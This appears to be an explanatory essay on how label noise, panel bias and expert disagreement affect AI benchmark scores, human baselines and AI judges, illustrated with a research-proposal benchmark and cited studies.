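### Whose taste the labels represent

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27. Four more supplied the remaining 27, and the other four supplied none. A model that matched all of the first two researchers' labels and guessed the rest would score about 85% on TASTE without learning anything about what the other eight think.

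The confidence filter probably contributed to this imbalance. People differ in how readily they call themselves strongly confident, so the filter gives more influence to those who often report strong confidence, whether or not they are better judges. Before the limit of ten pairs per proposal was applied, one researcher supplied 110 of the 166 labels. A limit on labels per researcher would address the imbalance directly.

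When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier scores, some tried to imitate individual researchers, often by developing simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked. One explanation described the most frequent contributor as a conservative scorer who usually gave a 3. The examples helped some models and hurt others.

The held-out researchers provide a check on the labels. Their majority agreed with the label on 63 pairs and disagreed on 16, so a vote might have reversed some of those 16 labels. They split evenly on six pairs, and their scores gave no clear preference on the other seven.

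These contested labels don't explain the models' low scores. Even on the 63 pairs where the held-out researchers agreed with the label, Fable 5 matched it only 64% of the time. Replacing the labels with the held-out majority's view, wherever there was one, would lower Fable 5's score on those pairs by only two or three points.

#### How solid the 77% is

Baig and colleagues computed the human baseline by taking a held-out score for each proposal in a pair and checking whether the higher score went to the proposal that the label favored. The two scores often came from different people, because when the proposals answered different questions, there was often no held-out researcher who had scored both. For most pairs, the baseline therefore doesn't describe how well any one person did.

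Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates human agreement because it can compare scores from researchers who grade more or less harshly. Suppose the label favors proposal A over proposal B, but a harsh researcher gives A a 3 and a lenient one gives B a 4. The method counts this as a disagreement, even if both researchers would have preferred A after reading the two proposals. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but these were only 50 of the 92 pairs.

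The baseline also depends on which pairs are kept. To limit each proposal to ten pairs, Baig and colleagues had to drop some pairs that contained the four recurring proposals. When they chose randomly which ones to drop, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%. When they removed all pairs with those four proposals, 52 pairs remained and human agreement fell to about 70%.

Fable 5 scored 62% on those 52 pairs, 8 points behind the researchers, compared with a 17-point gap on the full test. Even if all the pairs are independent, the margin of error for the gap is roughly 13 points on the full test and about 18 points on the smaller set. The researchers probably did better than Fable 5 on the full test, but nobody can tell from these data whether the true difference is large.

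#### Filters chosen by agreement

Baig and colleagues justified their confidence and score-gap filters by showing that the filters raised agreement with the held-out researchers. They then used the same researchers' scores to estimate the human baseline. This can make the baseline too high, because a filter may have raised agreement partly by luck.

For example, suppose four possible filters each leave 85 pairs, and the true agreement rate is 70% for all of them. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the four sets of pairs don't overlap, the highest measured rate will average 75%. A test maker who picks that filter and reports 75% will overstate human performance by 5 points.

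The real effect is probably smaller. The sets of pairs overlap, and keeping confident judgments and large score gaps would have been a sensible plan before anyone saw the data. The rule for limiting recurring proposals also didn't depend on the agreement rate. But the researchers reported agreement for 24 combinations of confidence, discussion stage, question type and score gap, and the answer key uses the combinations with the highest rates. They also collected scores for 24 more questions, which they considered lower in quality because agreement was much lower.

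Any luck in choosing the filters would raise the human score without raising the models' scores. The filters also make the pairs easier by removing close calls, but that should help both humans and models. To separate the two effects, a test maker could choose the filters using half of the questions and measure agreement on the other half. Asking a few new researchers to score the 50 proposals would be better still, because they could also compare the two proposals in each pair directly.

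### Too little time to judge

The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then 60 minutes to discuss them, which is an average of six minutes of reading and scoring and four of discussion per proposal. Some readers objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. They also thought the models had done too little reasoning and should have been able to search the web.

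The objection seems fair, particularly for labels meant to represent expert judgment. A researcher with six minutes can't check whether somebody has already run the experiment, and overlooking earlier work was a known cause of disagreement. A separate comparison by Baig and colleagues supports the objection. Researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussing them or rating their confidence, and each kind won about half the time. The reviewers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split may not mean that the AI's proposals were as good as the human ones. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers needed more time and a discussion.

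Another objection is that the researchers could discuss the proposals with someone and revise their scores, while the models couldn't. The benchmark's makers replied that a capable model should use extra reasoning more efficiently than a scripted debate, and that they had tested the models at high reasoning settings. Only Fable 5 clearly improved with more reasoning. But they accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

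A small follow-up could test both objections. Researchers could spend an hour on each of 20 proposals, with access to earlier papers, and the models could have the same papers and discuss the proposals with each other. If agreement among the researchers rose well above 77%, haste probably made the original labels less reliable. If it stayed about the same, the disagreements more likely come from different expectations and values.

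## What a model's score against panel labels means

If we treat a model's score as a measure of how often the model is right, errors in the panel's labels can distort it. The size of the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the model tends to make the same mistakes as the panel.

The simplest case is a test with two options per item, where the model's errors have nothing to do with the panel's. Suppose each label is right with probability q and the model is right with probability a. They match if both are right, which has probability aq. They also match if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong option to choose, and this has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). The expected score is therefore

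score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A perfect model's score equals the share of panel labels that are correct. If the labels are majority votes of five independent experts who are each right 60% of the time, it scores about 68%.

| True accuracy of the model | Score if 70% of labels are right | If 80% are right | If 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
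| 90% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Wrong labels pull every score toward 50%, which makes models look more alike. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that the expected gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, where q is the share of labels that are right. If 80% of the labels are right, a true gap of 10 points becomes a gap of 6. Random variation in the scores stays about the same, so detecting the gap takes about 2.8 times as many items (1/0.6²).

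A test maker who knows q can undo the effect by solving for a:

a = (score + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

If 80% of the labels are right (q = 0.8), a score of 68% implies a true accuracy of 80%. But a test maker who wrongly believes that 90% of the labels are right would calculate an accuracy of 72.5% from the same score. The correction therefore depends on a good estimate of q, which, without an answer key, usually has to come from how often experts agree.

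### From agreement to accuracy

The researchers who checked TASTE's labels agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. If two experts are equally able and err independently, their agreement rate is a² + (1 − a)², where a is now the accuracy of each. Setting this equal to 0.77 gives

a = (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.54) / 2 ≈ 0.87

So 77% agreement would mean that each expert is right about 87% of the time. This is higher than 77% because two experts who are each wrong on 13% of items, usually different ones, disagree on 23%.

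The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Every item has two options, and one of them is correct.
- The experts are equally able. If the labels were right 95% of the time, an expert who matched 77% of them would be right only 80% of the time.
- The experts are right more often than wrong. An accuracy of 13% would produce the same agreement.
- Their errors are independent, which also requires that no items are harder than others.

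The last assumption matters most. If the experts' errors are correlated with coefficient r, their agreement rate is 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r). An agreement rate of 77% then implies an accuracy of 85% if r is 0.1, but only 74% if r is 0.4. If r is 0.54, the experts could be no more accurate than chance. So 87% is an upper limit on their accuracy if their errors are positively correlated.

Shared errors can also make a perfect model look worse than a human. Suppose one expert supplies the labels and another takes the test. Each is right 74% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The second expert scores 77%, while a perfect model scores 74% because it matches the labels only when they are right.

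### When a model shares the panel's mistakes

A model can score well by making the same mistakes as the panel. Suppose a test has 100 items and the panel's bias makes 20 of the labels wrong. The table shows four possible models.

| Model | Items it gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right on every item | 100 | 80 |
| Copies 10 of the wrong labels, right on the rest | 90 | 90 |
| Copies all 20 wrong labels, right on the rest | 80 | 100 |
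| Copies all 20 wrong labels, errs on 10 other items | 70 | 90 |

A model that is right on all 100 items scores 80, because 20 of the panel's labels are wrong. A model that copies the panel's bias and errs on 10 other items scores 90, though it is right on only 70. Another model also scores 90 but is right on 90 items.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that errors in the labels can completely reverse a ranking of models. Suppose several models are right on every item that the labels get right, and differ only in how often they are right when the labels are wrong. On a two-option test, the best of these models gets the lowest score because it disagrees with the labels most often. As an illustration, they used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, as the labels for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then simulated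 better versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers, and the better versions ranked lower. When Llama-3 70B supplied the labels for ten real models, the order changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

Rankings can go wrong in less extreme cases too. Only the items on which two models give different answers affect which one scores higher, so a reliable ranking requires the labels to be about equally accurate on the items that only A gets right and the items that only B gets right. Suppose model A alone is right on 20 items and model B alone is right on 12, so A's true lead is 8. If 90% of the labels are right on both sets, A leads by 6.4 on average. If the labels are right on 60% of A's items and 90% of B's, A gains 12 points from its own items and 1.2 from B's mislabeled ones, while B gains 10.8 from its own and 8 from A's. B then leads by 5.6. This could easily happen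 if A is better because it recognizes wrong answers that are written well enough to fool the panel.

The number of possible grades also matters. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an imperfect judge who grades answers as good or bad will still rank models correctly, given enough answers, if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more grades, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 3 and recognizes every bad and every excellent answer, but gives 80% of middling answers a 1 and the rest a 2. A model that always writes middling answers deserves an average of 2 but gets 1.2. A model that writes 60% bad answers and 40% excellent ones deserves and gets 1.8, so it ranks first, even though the judge treated both models alike.

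#### Training on the scores

AI developers also use human judgments to train models, and a bias in the labels matters more there. Training the model that is right on 70 items and scores 90 to score higher would at first improve its judgment, because it would correct the 10 errors it doesn't share with the panel. It would then be right on 80 items and score 100. After that, correcting any of the 20 errors it shares with the panel would lower its score.

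Training on the panel's labels would harm a model that started out right on all 100 items. The model would gain 20 points by learning the panel's mistakes. If the panel were biased toward polished prose, the model could apply the same bias to proposals that no expert had seen. A test on new items wouldn't reveal the problem if the same panel had labeled them.

When a model is clearly worse than the panel, most of its disagreements with the panel are its own mistakes. Panel labels are therefore much safer for training such a model than for training one that may be better than the panel.

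#### Models that may be better than the panel

If a model's score is higher than the share of labels that are right, the model must have made some of the same mistakes as the panel. A very high score can therefore be a bad sign, but test makers rarely know how many labels are right.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average expert when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose the experts' average accuracy is a. If they tend to be right on the same items, two experts are both right, and therefore agree, at least a² of the time. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree 77% of the time, the limit is 88%. The model passes the test if its agreement with the majority label, which serves as a lower limit on its accuracy, is above the experts'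 limit. By this test, several models of the time were probably better than the average person at judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence implies another.

The lower limit holds only if, when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the panel's mistake. A shared bias breaks this condition. Suppose each member of a large panel is right on 87% of the ordinary items and 13% of the 20 misleading ones. Two experts agree about 77% of the time, and each is right on 72 items on average. The model that copied the bias scores 90 against the panel's labels but is right on only 70 items. Because 90 is above the 88% limit, the method would certify the model as better than the average expert.

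Test makers can learn more by having new experts examine the items where the model and the label disagree. For the perfect model, these would be the 20 items with wrong labels. But for the model that copied all 20 wrong labels and made 10 errors of its own, they would include only those 10 errors. New experts should therefore also check a random sample of the items where the model and the label agree.

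### Choosing a human baseline

Since a perfect model may score only 80%, test makers often compare a model with a human baseline. The most obvious baseline is how often an expert agrees with the panel's majority, but this rate is too high if the panel includes that expert.

On a panel of three experts, an expert disagrees with the majority only when the other two both vote the other way. If all three flip coins, this happens a quarter of the time, so each expert agrees with the majority 75% of the time, while a model that guesses agrees only 50% of the time.

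The problem is smaller for good experts, but it still exists. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, each matches their majority vote 84% of the time. A fourth expert who is equally good but had no vote matches it 74% of the time. A model as good as these experts would also score 74%, and would wrongly seem to be 10 points behind them.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of 11 AI models, all now old, with human ratings on 20 datasets. Where items had several ratings, usually three, the paper estimated the best score a model could be expected to reach by comparing single raters' answers with the pooled answers of all the raters. Most models scored well below this level. If the pooled answers included the rater's own, the estimate was too high, and part of the shortfall came from the method.

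Experts should be scored with a leave-one-out comparison, which compares each expert with only the other experts. The model should be scored against the same reduced panels. Scoring it against the full panel could overstate its performance relative to the experts, because the full panel's labels may be more accurate.

The baseline also depends on how well the human participants do the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that claims of superhuman performance on language tests were poorly supported. It recommends training the human participants properly, paying them more and publishing their individual answers, so that others can recalculate the baseline and see how the best and worst participants did.

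#### The alternative annotator test

A model's score can be a few points below a human baseline by chance, or because of a real but tolerable difference. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human judge. It has five steps:

1. Set one expert aside.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining experts agree with the model and how many agree with the expert set aside.
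3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the expert's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the model being cheaper. If so, the model beats that expert.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

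Suppose that on 100 items, the model and an expert tie on 70, the model does better on 12 and the expert does better on 18. The model does at least as well on 82% of the items and the expert on 88%. If the allowance ε is 0.2, the model has to beat 68%, and it does so by a statistically significant margin. If ε is 0.1, it has to beat 78%, and its 4-point lead could easily be luck, so the model fails the test with the same answers.

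Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts' time costs the most. These values make sense for deciding whom to hire, but they make the test most lenient when the humans are experts, so a pass doesn't show that the model's judgment is as good as theirs. In simulations where humans and models were equally accurate, the models passed with fewer than 50 items at ε = 0.2 but didn't pass when ε was below 0.1.

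Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models that are now old. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method. They recommend using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items for the test.

Calderon and colleagues found that even a weak model can do well when most of the labels are the same. In SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score of 5 for consistency with the original article. The small model Mistral-v3 passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. For lopsided labels, the researchers suggest giving rare scores more weight.

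They also prove that the ideal judge under this test always predicts the panel's majority vote. This judge scores at least as well as every expert on every item, whether or not the majority is right. In the example with 20 wrong labels, the ideal judge is the model that copies all 20.

#### When experts rate different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human votes for each item, replaces one of them with the model's vote, and measures Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, for example, it may fall no lower than 0.56.

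Across 20 datasets and 18 models, a model passed in 71 of 201 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues picked the best prompt for each case afterwards. The results depended strongly on the task. All 11 models tested on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

One dataset, a set of photographs, has a separate answer key, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test had passed the right models. The average person was right on 94% of the photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, but weaker evidence that it works for value judgments, where a whole panel may lean the same way. Omar and colleagues note that every test based on human votes has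 this limitation.

The test also stops being useful when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Agreement among reviewers on the mock NIH panels averaged 0.09 before discussion, which is too low for this test. A model can also pass while ignoring a minority, since simulated models that followed the larger of two camps usually passed.

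#### HealthBench and GDPval

For GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced them. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

Because some labels are wrong, the 5-point gap in agreement understates the gap in accuracy. If each comparison is a choice between two options and all errors are independent, 71% agreement between experts implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A grader that matches such experts 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so the accuracy gap is about 8 points. If the grader shared some of the experts' biases, the accuracy gap would be larger.

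In HealthBench, an AI grader decides whether answers to health questions meet criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI measured how well the grader, GPT-4.1, and individual physicians each matched other physicians' verdicts. The grader did better than the average physician in five of the test's seven themes. This shows that it was a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but not that its verdicts were medically correct, because the physicians' verdicts were the answer key.

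### More items or more raters

Test makers with a fixed budget must choose between labeling many items once and labeling fewer items several times. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, single votes on more items are better for finding out which of two models is more accurate, even though majority votes produce more accurate labels.

Suppose a test maker can collect at most 300 votes from experts who are each right 70% of the time, and wants to compare two models. One model is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other, and the two give different answers on 30% of the items.

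| | 300 items, one vote each | 100 items, three votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 70% | 78% |
| Expected gap between the models | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Chance that the better model scores higher | about 90% | about 85% |

Three votes per item make the expected gap larger, but random variation grows even more because there are fewer items. Dorner and Hardt compared single votes with three votes per item in nearly five billion configurations of accuracy, gap and budget, and single votes did better every time.

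The theorem assumes that experts are right more often than wrong on every item. Collecting one vote per item can be worse than collecting several votes on fewer items if label errors systematically favor the worse model, if extra votes mainly improve the labels on items that the better model wins, or if new items take much more effort to produce than extra votes. The last condition is realistic for research proposals, which take much longer to write than to rate. The extra items must also be independent, unlike TASTE's overlapping pairs.

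Single votes also don't show how often experts agree. Without that, the test maker would know which model did better but would have no human baseline and no way to estimate how many labels are wrong. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most items and several on a random sample.

Google researchers found that whether a test benefits more from extra items or extra raters depends on its aim. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) used ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related posts to simulate tests with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. Adding items generally helped more when the aim was to see how well a model matched the majority vote. Adding raters helped more when the aim was to capture the range of opinion, as soft labels do, and a test often needed over ten per item.

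Korn and Welty therefore consider the usual one to five raters insufficient in many cases. This doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt, who assume that each item has a correct answer and ask only which model gives it more often. One vote is some evidence of which answer is right, but almost no evidence of how opinion is split. Korn and Welty also found that about 1,000 ratings in total can give reproducible results if the test maker strikes the right balance for the chosen measure. With the wrong balance, even more ratings can lead to unreliable conclusions.

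### Saving expert labels with AI judges

Expert votes are expensive, so many test makers have an AI judge grade most of the answers. The judge's errors distort the scores much as wrong labels do. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. A model whose answers are good half the time scores 55%, and one whose answers are good 90% of the time scores 83%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the share of good answers at which the judge's errors cancel out. For this judge it is about 67%, so models below that level score too high and models above it score too low.

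A judge can agree with the experts at a high rate and still be seriously biased. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time can make a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it can reverse a true difference of almost 30 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, the judge would need to agree with the correct verdicts more than 99% of the time for every model to guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

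Test makers can correct the bias with a small number of expert labels. Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers from the same model, the judge accepts 82% and the experts accept 75%. The judge's rate on the sample is 7 points too high, so subtracting 7 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

The corrected estimate is less noisy than one based on the 200 expert labels alone if the judge's verdicts correlate strongly with the experts'. With the best version of the correction and unlimited AI verdicts, the expert labels are worth this many times their number:

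1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' verdicts on the model's answers. 200 labels are worth 267 when the correlation is 0.5, and about 392 when it is 0.7.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no better at grading than the model is at the task, meaning the judge's agreement rate is at most the model's true score. In that case, the AI judge's verdicts, however many there are, help at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased correction does better on randomly chosen items. This limit is serious for new models, which are often better than the models available to judge them.

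The savings were usually smaller in practice. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. With yes-or-no verdicts, it reached two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of the expert labels for some models but did not fully double it for any.

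Larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge may easily see whether a report meets a clear criterion that a model would struggle to satisfy. Grading is less likely to be much easier when the task is itself a judgment, such as deciding which of two proposals is better.

A test maker should also estimate the correction separately for each model, since a judge may score one too high and another too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compared several corrections across school subjects and found that one with separate calibration for each model was the most consistently reliable. In one subject, the uncorrected scores were far too high for both models. In others, the uncorrected comparison between models was nearly right, but only because the judge had misjudged both by about the same amount.

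These corrections make the AI judge's scores match what the experts would have said on average. If the experts share a bias, the corrected scores will contain it. A test maker might even remove a difference between the judge and the panel that arose because the judge was right.

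## Scoring models against the spread of expert opinion

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. Test makers can keep that information by using a soft label, which records how the votes split, and asking the model for a probability instead of a verdict, though this changes which models score highest.

### One item with a 7 to 3 split

Suppose ten experts compare two research proposals, and seven choose A while three choose B. One model assigns a 100% probability to A being better, and another assigns 70%. Both favor A, so they score the same on agreement with the majority label. If the test maker also grades confidence against that label, the certain model scores higher, because the label leaves out the three votes for B.

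The result changes if the test maker draws one of the ten experts at random and grades each model on how well it predicted that expert's vote. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the predicted probability of A and the outcome, counted as 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. Lower scores are better. The model that was certain of A scores 0 if the expert chose A and 1 if the expert chose B, so it averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The model that gave A a 70% probability does better, averaging 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

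In general, if a share p of the experts chose A and the model gives A the probability q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term on the right is the model's error about the split, which is zero when q equals p. The second term comes from disagreement among the experts, and no model can remove it. With a 7 to 3 split, the second term is 0.21.

If the penalty were the gap between the probability and the vote, rather than the square of that gap, the certain model would win again, with a penalty of 0.30 against 0.42.

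Cross-entropy is a harsher alternative:

−p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

It is also lowest when q equals p, but the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

| Model's probability for A | Brier score, majority label | Brier score, random expert | Cross-entropy, random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
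| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a model gives one answer 100% probability and a single expert disagrees, cross-entropy makes the model's score for the whole test infinitely bad, so test makers usually need to cap the probabilities, for example at 99%. The Brier score seems the better default when a test has only a few votes per item.

Both scores differ little between good and bad models on contested items. A model that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best possible score on this item. A test made up of such items would need many of them to separate models reliably.

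#### How well ten votes measure a split

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how a whole profession would split. If the experts are a random sample, a 7 to 3 vote for A is compatible with anywhere from about 40% to 89% of the profession preferring A. If the profession were evenly divided, ten random experts would still split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

Small panels give poor estimates of how divided experts are. If 70% of a profession prefers A, three randomly chosen experts will all agree 37% of the time, so many contested items will look settled. Measuring the split on one item to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 votes, far more than most test makers can afford.

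Two models can be compared without an accurate estimate of how experts split on each item. The formula for the expected Brier score holds for every randomly drawn vote, so the errors from small panels average out over many items, even with one vote on each. Determining whether a particular item is contested takes many more votes on that item.

### The perspectivist case

Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data often call their approach perspectivism. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that the usual practice of minimizing variation between annotators wrongly assumes a single ground truth. Some variation is genuine, because the question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and Plank thinks such variation should affect how researchers collect data, train models and evaluate them.

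*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) makes a similar case against majority votes on subjective questions. It cites earlier work by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty to argue that forcing a single answer loses valuable nuance. It adds that majority votes can leave out minority views and produce inconsistent labels.

Majority votes can label similar posts inconsistently even when every annotator applies a consistent standard. Suppose half of a pool of annotators considers a certain kind of insult hateful and the other half doesn't. Two nearly identical posts each go to three annotators. If the first post gets two annotators from the stricter half and the second gets one, the majority labels the first post hateful and the second acceptable. A model that judges both posts by the same standard would lose a point on one of them.

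*The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review, calls majority voting a main source of demographic discrimination in labeling. It argues that the consensus typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective because the largest group of annotators outvotes everyone else. That is a serious problem for labels about hate speech, where the people an insult targets may understand it best. Demographic groups may not be the right ones to track on a panel of specialists, whose disagreements may have more to do with their methods. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against treating membership in a marginalized group as proof that someone has the relevant insight. But they also reject the idea that disagreement matters only for subjective questions; a lone dissenter may have spotted a real mistake.

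Most published data can't support a perspectivist analysis. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets that rate how good arguments are, and only 24 include the individual ratings. The creators of three datasets excluded annotators who disagreed with their colleagues, and the creators of only five selected annotators to balance characteristics such as gender or political views. Test makers can provide individual ratings with almost no extra work by publishing the ballots they already have.

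#### Choosing whose votes count

A soft label of 70% to 30% doesn't show who the 30% are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that anyone who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why. In its method, the person using the system states whose votes count and in what proportion, as if filling the seats of a jury.

An AI model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

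The jury's composition can change the majority label. Suppose 80% of the people targeted by an insult call it toxic, compared with 30% of everyone else. If the targets make up a tenth of the annotators, 35% of all annotators call it toxic and the majority label is "not toxic". If they fill half of the jury's seats, 55% of the jury calls it toxic and the majority label becomes "toxic".

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's classifications. The method also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels.

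The maker of an expert benchmark could give half of the jury seats to theorists and half to experimentalists, then report how the labels change under other divisions. Someone still has to justify the division, and a test maker could pick one that favors a preferred answer. But a majority vote of ordinary experts also gives some groups more influence than others, and that influence is undisclosed. A more serious weakness is that an AI model predicts the jurors' votes. If it predicts a small group's votes poorly, giving that group more seats would amplify the error.

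### Experts who accept more than one answer

Even a full record of the votes doesn't show which experts found both "yes" and "no" reasonable but had to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem rating indeterminacy and proposes letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 40% of experts think only "yes" is a reasonable answer to whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, 30% think only "no" is, and 30% accept both. If the last group picks at random when forced to choose, 55% of the votes are "yes" and 45% are "no". If they all give the reply the benefit of the doubt and vote "no", only 40% of the votes are "yes". The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, but the soft label and the majority label both change. If the experts can select both answers, 70% accept "yes" and 60%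 accept "no" in either case.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can't recover the full set of acceptable answers from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when more than one answer seems acceptable. A 55% to 45% split could come from experts who find both answers reasonable or from experts who each see only one reasonable answer.

This affects which model a test maker would choose as a judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including judging relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and then checked how well each judge did at practical jobs such as filtering out bad content. The judges that looked best under forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the study's own method. In a preprint of the study, which covered eight models, Mistral Small ranked second from the bottom on a toxicity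 task under standard forced-choice ratings, but first when the scoring accounted for multiple reasonable answers.

These results depend partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who ticked one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values taken from the AI judges' behavior. If people rarely find more than one answer reasonable, the advantage over the best forced-choice measures is small.

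The simplest remedy is a "maybe" option with clear instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable. Test makers who already have forced-choice votes can collect both those and ratings that allow "maybe" on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as full ratings for every item. If even that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a measure that ranks judges exactly as cross-entropy against the human votes does. It did better than measures based on the majority answer.

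### Modeling each expert separately

Another approach is to treat each expert as a separate target. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi et al., 2026) tested this on about 300 product ideas that AI systems generated from patents. Experts in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry gave about 3,000 scores for qualities such as innovativeness, technical validity and market size.

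In many cases, the experts agreed on exact scores no more than chance would predict. For example, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.23 for user need among the language technology experts and −0.28 for technical validity among the chemists. The experts agreed somewhat more about which ideas belonged in the top half.

Hirota and colleagues then asked AI judges to predict a particular expert's score for a new idea. A personalized judge saw up to nine examples of that expert's earlier scores, while an aggregate judge saw up to nine from the expert's colleagues. A third judge saw only the scoring instructions, and its predictions were often hardly better than chance.

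The personalized judges usually matched the experts most closely. The table shows how many of the ideas in each expert's top half were also in the judge's top half.

| Quality | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| User need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

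A judge that picked half the ideas at random would get about 50%, so even the personalized judges were far from accurate. They did better on four of the six qualities on this measure, and on five of the six on a related measure that compared the ideas scored above each rater's median.

Part of the advantage probably comes from learning how harsh an expert is. One expert gave an idea for customizing medical record software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalized judge also gave it a 2 and the aggregate judge gave it a 4, but the two judges' explanations described the idea in much the same way. Harshness can't explain the results in the table, though, because each expert's top half depends only on the order of that expert's scores. So the personalized judges also seem to have learned something about what individual experts value, at least for technical validity and market size.

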